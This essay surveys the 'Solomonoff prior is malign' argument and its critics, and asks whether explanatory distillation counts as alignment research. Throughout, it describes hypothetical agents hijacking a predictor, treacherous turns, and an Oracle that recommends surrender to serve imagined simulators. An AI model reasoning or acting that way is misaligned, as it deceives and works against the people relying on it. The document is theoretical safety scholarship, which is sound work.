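Wentworth thought that Christiano's point about feedback came closer to the central issue than his own explanation had. He added that the feedback need not come after the decision. If people can tell which answer is right for every kind of case the agents could recognise, they can train the predictor on such cases beforehand. Christiano answered that they would also have to find the relevant cases in advance, because otherwise the first one they met might be fatal.

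### Kosoy on cartesian agents

Kosoy thinks that Xu makes a general danger look like a peculiarity of one prior. Xu calls the Solomonoff prior "very strange" and its notion of simplicity unintuitive, and suggests that the problem might be irrelevant in practice because the prior is difficult to compute. Kosoy thinks the same attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that is cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world.

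She explains this with a story. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. It has no memories and soon understands the local laws of nature, but it wonders why it is this being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. It works out what civilisations tend to arise in simple universes, and finds that many of them would want to simulate a world like this one from the summoned being's point of view. The simulation hypothesis does little to explain the laws of nature, but it explains very well why the being is in such a special position. The being therefore decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to do what they want.

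The story doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. The being needs a preference for simple explanations, a cartesian outlook and enough intelligence to reason about other universes. A cartesian agent also needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which connect a description of the world to what the agent observes. In a Solomonoff predictor, the output channel makes this connection. Kosoy thinks that malign hypotheses win because their bridge rules take fewer bits to specify. This is the same difference in output channel length that Christiano illustrated with 600 and 1,000 bits. She expects the speed prior and neural networks to be vulnerable too, and thinks that a reliable defence probably has to get rid of the cartesian outlook.

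One commenter doubted that a sensible reasoner would act on such an argument, and was confident that no theory about other universes could persuade them to stab their own family. They suggested building an AI that stops and asks for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and that if it ignored small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would still dominate, because a cartesian agent would find them astronomically more likely than the truth.

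Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she works on in which hypotheses need no bridge rules. She says it removes the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage but not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that it removes one advantage but doubted that this is enough, because the agents would still gain from concentrating on the users they can influence. Kosoy presented her review as informal and left the mathematics for later, so her claim about neural networks, like the original argument, is unproven.

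Kosoy's point is still largely fair as a criticism of the essay. Xu held something close to the wider view. He told a commenter that the malignness of the Solomonoff prior probably doesn't matter in practice, but that similar arguments apply to cases that do matter. The essay covers this in one sentence near the end, on neural networks. Wyeth later came to take the argument more seriously, though with many reservations, because Solomonoff induction does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, a reason related to Kosoy's.

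Xu probably contributed to the problem by defining the prior first, which makes it look essential to everything that follows. After rereading Christiano and Xu, David Matolcsi chose the opposite order in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He thinks the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction, so he begins with how simulators might manipulate an AI that answers questions and introduces the prior only in his last section.

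## How researchers used the post, and whether explaining counts as research

The first readers of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mostly thanked Xu for saving them work. One was glad of a summary of posts they had "wanted to read for a long time", and another predicted that the essay would "immediately be the standard resource on this topic". LessWrong's moderators curated it, recommending it to the whole site, and praised it for summarising complex material in a "(moderately) accessible fashion". Others didn't take the argument seriously. One enjoyed the essay as a kind of science fiction story, and another thought the subject was close to asking how many angels can dance on the head of a pin.

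By June 2026 the essay had 180 points on LessWrong. No other post on the site's *Malign Prior Arguments* page had more than 131, and Mikulik's clarification, which covers much of the same material, had 20. Curation brings a post extra readers, so the gap can't all be due to Xu's writing.

Users nominated 400 posts for LessWrong's *2020 Review*. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), 121 of these received the review required to reach the final vote, in which 211 users cast 2,877 votes. The organisers asked people to vote for posts that had made a significant intellectual contribution. In 2023 they printed Xu's essay in *The Carving of Reality*, a four-book set of 43 essays by 29 authors, although Xu had said that very little of it was original. *Book Launch* (2023) lists it in the volume on forming accurate beliefs, not the one on AI alignment. The organisers considered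 length and fit as well as votes in choosing essays, so we can't infer an essay's exact rank from its inclusion.

They also paid reviewers a total of $3,600. Wentworth received $500 and Kosoy $400, each for all their reviews that year. In February 2022, sixteen months after Xu's essay appeared, the organiser who announced the prizes singled out their reviews of it as good and described its subject as "a concept I've found confusing to think about".

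### What later writers did with the argument

The most detailed objection came from Michael Cohen, who went through Christiano's 2016 post almost line by line in 2021. Xu's version had been out for seven months, but Cohen worked from the original.

Cohen imagines the agents living on a Turing machine's work tapes, the strips of memory where it does its calculations. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape, and nothing on that tape affects the work tapes, so the agents can't see the output or find out which events in their world determine it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine with the same inhabitants that writes a 0.

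According to Cohen, if somebody is using the agents' world to make predictions and has not yet discarded it, the agents can infer only that their output has so far matched some stream of data in the user's world. Any deliberate change might end the simulation, so Cohen thinks their best policy is to carry on as before and that attempting a treacherous turn would be suicide.

Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know their channel, because they can send signals through many plausible channels without ever learning whether any worked. Nearly all these guesses will be wrong, but he thinks the agents' channels would still take far fewer bits to specify than the user's camera, as in his example with the 400-bit gap.

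Cohen then calculated how many bits the guessing would take. A machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes, each showing a 0 or a 1, can be in 80 different situations. In each one it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, and a random guess has about a 1 in 2^127 chance of being right. That is equivalent to about 127 bits, almost as many as Xu allowed for his entire Game of Life universe.

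The figure is less damaging than it looks, because the intended program also needs one particular output rule, which takes the same 127 bits on a machine of the same size. Cohen's other complaint seems stronger to me than the calculation alone would suggest.

Sensible agents who are unsure about something do not normally pick an answer at random and then act as if they knew it. Cohen thinks they would do so here only if something had overridden their judgement, and a program that builds in such behaviour needs extra bits.

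A reader of Xu's essay raised a simpler version of the same question by asking how the agents would know which way to push the output. Xu answered that they can work out where people use the prior for important decisions. If several users are running the same agents, the agents can choose one of those users at random, since a hundredth of the resources is better than none. Cohen would presumably object to the random choice.

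In August 2022 Charlie Steiner gave his verdict in the title of a post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

Two years later nostalgebraist, who quoted both Xu and Christiano, developed his worry about agents who reason about a prior they can't compute. He considered whether they might study a computable imitation of it. But people who need answers in a reasonable time would build an imitation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before predicting anything is extremely slow. The agents would then be able to influence only the exact prior, which they can't compute, and not the practical imitations.

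One reply compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government, and the reply argued that the agents likewise need only a rough understanding of the user. nostalgebraist answered that a rough understanding is not always enough, because in some systems a tiny departure from the ideal case changes the result completely. For example, air flowing past a wing forms a thin boundary layer that a model with no friction would miss. He suspected that the malign prior was such a case, because the agents would be trying to compute a prior that contains them.

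Matolcsi makes his simpler argument with a story. Humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether humanity's president will be more satisfied in ten years if they fight some aliens or if they give in to the aliens' territorial demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, since simulating one Oracle at an important moment takes little compute and somebody might do it millions of times. It also guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, so they would show it a disappointed president if it recommended war. It therefore recommends giving in.

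Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities. Even if most copies of the Oracle are in simulations, the decision matters far more in the real world, where large parts of the universe depend on it, so he thinks people should weight each possibility by how much is at stake. His simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while those in the Solomonoff version may need only one, at a place in their universe that takes few bits to specify. Otherwise he considers the two arguments the same. A commenter welcomed his version because it made clear that no important step rests on a reliable calculation, and added that the original argument was no stronger in this respect.

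Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* names Christiano, not Xu. Wyeth had known the argument for some time and rejected it. He partly changed his mind after talking to several researchers at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He gives most of the credit to Sam Eisenstat, who explained the argument slightly differently.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Life in the agents' universe probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a very late moment may take too many bits to specify. Xu had argued that some very large numbers have short descriptions, but the agents need a late moment that also suits them. Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. The agents can single out only those important moments that are simple to describe, and there are only so many short descriptions. Such moments therefore become rarer, and the user gradually learns that nobody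 is intervening, though this could take many years. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

Cohen and Wyeth answered Christiano, while nostalgebraist and Matolcsi drew on both Christiano and Xu. Xu's wording has remained in use, though he gets less of the credit. Steiner and Matolcsi both repeat his title word for word in their own titles, rather than using Christiano's term, the "universal prior". LessWrong's page on the subject, which Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, describes the topic as variations on Christiano's argument.

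### Distilling as a way into research

In 2022 Wentworth publicly called for more people to take up distillation. He thought that many alignment researchers were bad or mediocre at explaining their work, and that even good explainers lost time to it. He had published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, and still didn't think he had explained it very well. Someone who helped write the introduction to infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Kosoy's proposed remedy, similarly wrote in a LessWrong review that they could now explain much of the theory better than the existing posts did.

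Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller chooses published research and explains it, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller works alongside particular researchers and writes up their ideas. His example of an adjunct was Xu, who had produced "decent distillations" of Hubinger's and Christiano's thinking. Wentworth believed Xu had done this to prepare for doing technical research later, and he expected others to do the same. He also expected long-term specialists in distillation to become better at it than people who did it temporarily.

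Xu's career fits this description. Within fourteen months of publishing the essay, he was working with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, and the two wrote the centre's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, with Ajeya Cotra. The report presents a research problem of its own, how to get a trained model to reveal what it knows, rather than explaining someone else's.

But Xu already worked at the centre when Wentworth cited him as an example, and people who tried the same route without success would be much harder to notice. Xu also had unusual access, since Hubinger was mentoring him around the time he wrote his explanatory posts. Wentworth says the hard part of becoming an adjunct is finding a researcher to work with. Xu's talent and contacts might have got him the job anyway, but the essay at least showed Christiano at length how well Xu understood his ideas.

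For people without such contacts, Wentworth recommended starting with published work and using the results to apply for a grant. One of the two funders he suggested, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed later that year with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. A chemistry student who read the call asked where to find research worth distilling and what a great distillation looked like. The student soon reported that a training course, the Distillation Alignment Practicum, had answered all their questions.

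### The case for counting it, and the case against

The best evidence that explaining counts as research is how other researchers responded to the essay. Wentworth had "long thought" that the argument overlooked major counterarguments, but had never written them down. He did so because Xu's essay was up for review. His review then drew Christiano and Kosoy into a discussion that went well beyond the essay.

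Part of that discussion concerned confidence thresholds, under which an AI acts only when its hypotheses agree strongly enough. Kosoy thought this could work once her theory had removed the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage. Christiano replied that it would fail if those hypotheses still had more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis would have to come within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could still explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not. They did not settle this, but they were now disagreeing about a much more precise question than whether the prior is malign.

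LessWrong's voters also seem willing to reward explanation. The site's published code has a file of past winners, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, which includes Xu's essay along with *Inner Alignment: Explain like I'm 12 Edition*, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* and *EfficientZero: How It Works*. One reviewer in the *2020 Review* called a "simpler and shorter explanation" of a series a huge contribution and suggested including it instead of the full series. Another gave a post 4 points instead of 9 only because it was unclear, although its content seemed very useful.

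This shows that the site values explanation, but not necessarily that it treats explanation as research. The favourite among all voters that year was a calculator for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19, and several people asked whether that was intellectual progress at all. A journal or a hiring committee might have a different standard for what counts as research.

The first argument against counting the post as research is that Xu proved nothing and did not claim to. His essay may also have made the argument look firmer than it was. Wentworth wrote in his review that it had become "a foundational argument/model" for thinking about agents that arise inside other systems, but also that it overlooked major objections. If a clear explanation leads people to build on an argument, it can also spread the argument's mistakes faster than a poor explanation would.

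The essay did not end the confusion. After reading it, nostalgebraist still thought the central question was unanswered, and Matolcsi thought its whole framing caused trouble. Wyeth needed a conversation to understand the argument. Olah and Carter might reply that this only shows how much explaining remained to be done, and Eisenstat's success with a slightly different explanation supports that view. But the continued confusion also means that popularity is a poor test of a distillation, since many of the people who gave the essay its 180 points may have enjoyed it without being able to reconstruct the argument.

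Language models have since made ordinary summaries very easy to produce. In the comments on Wentworth's 2022 call, one person asked when such models could start distilling LessWrong's older essays, and another expected that GPT-3's attempts would be "mostly entertaining". By August 2023 somebody was using GPT to write and publish a weekly summary of LessWrong. It is now hard to justify paying a person just to shorten a paper. The stronger case for Xu's work rests on what he added, such as python^10 and the Game of Life estimate, and on the objections that followed. A model could supply examples and estimates too, but somebody would still have to check them, as Xu's commenters did with his megabyte figure.

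An exchange under Wyeth's post shows that explaining can be hard to separate from research. One commenter proposed replacing Solomonoff induction with a version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total prediction error would still have a limit, so the commenter expected it to behave sensibly. Another objected that a program with its own goals could predict honestly until it mattered, then make a single false prediction, and offered to "maybe pay $400" for a post explaining why a limit on errors would rule that out. Writing that post would take research, because the writer would first have to find out whether the limit does rule it out.
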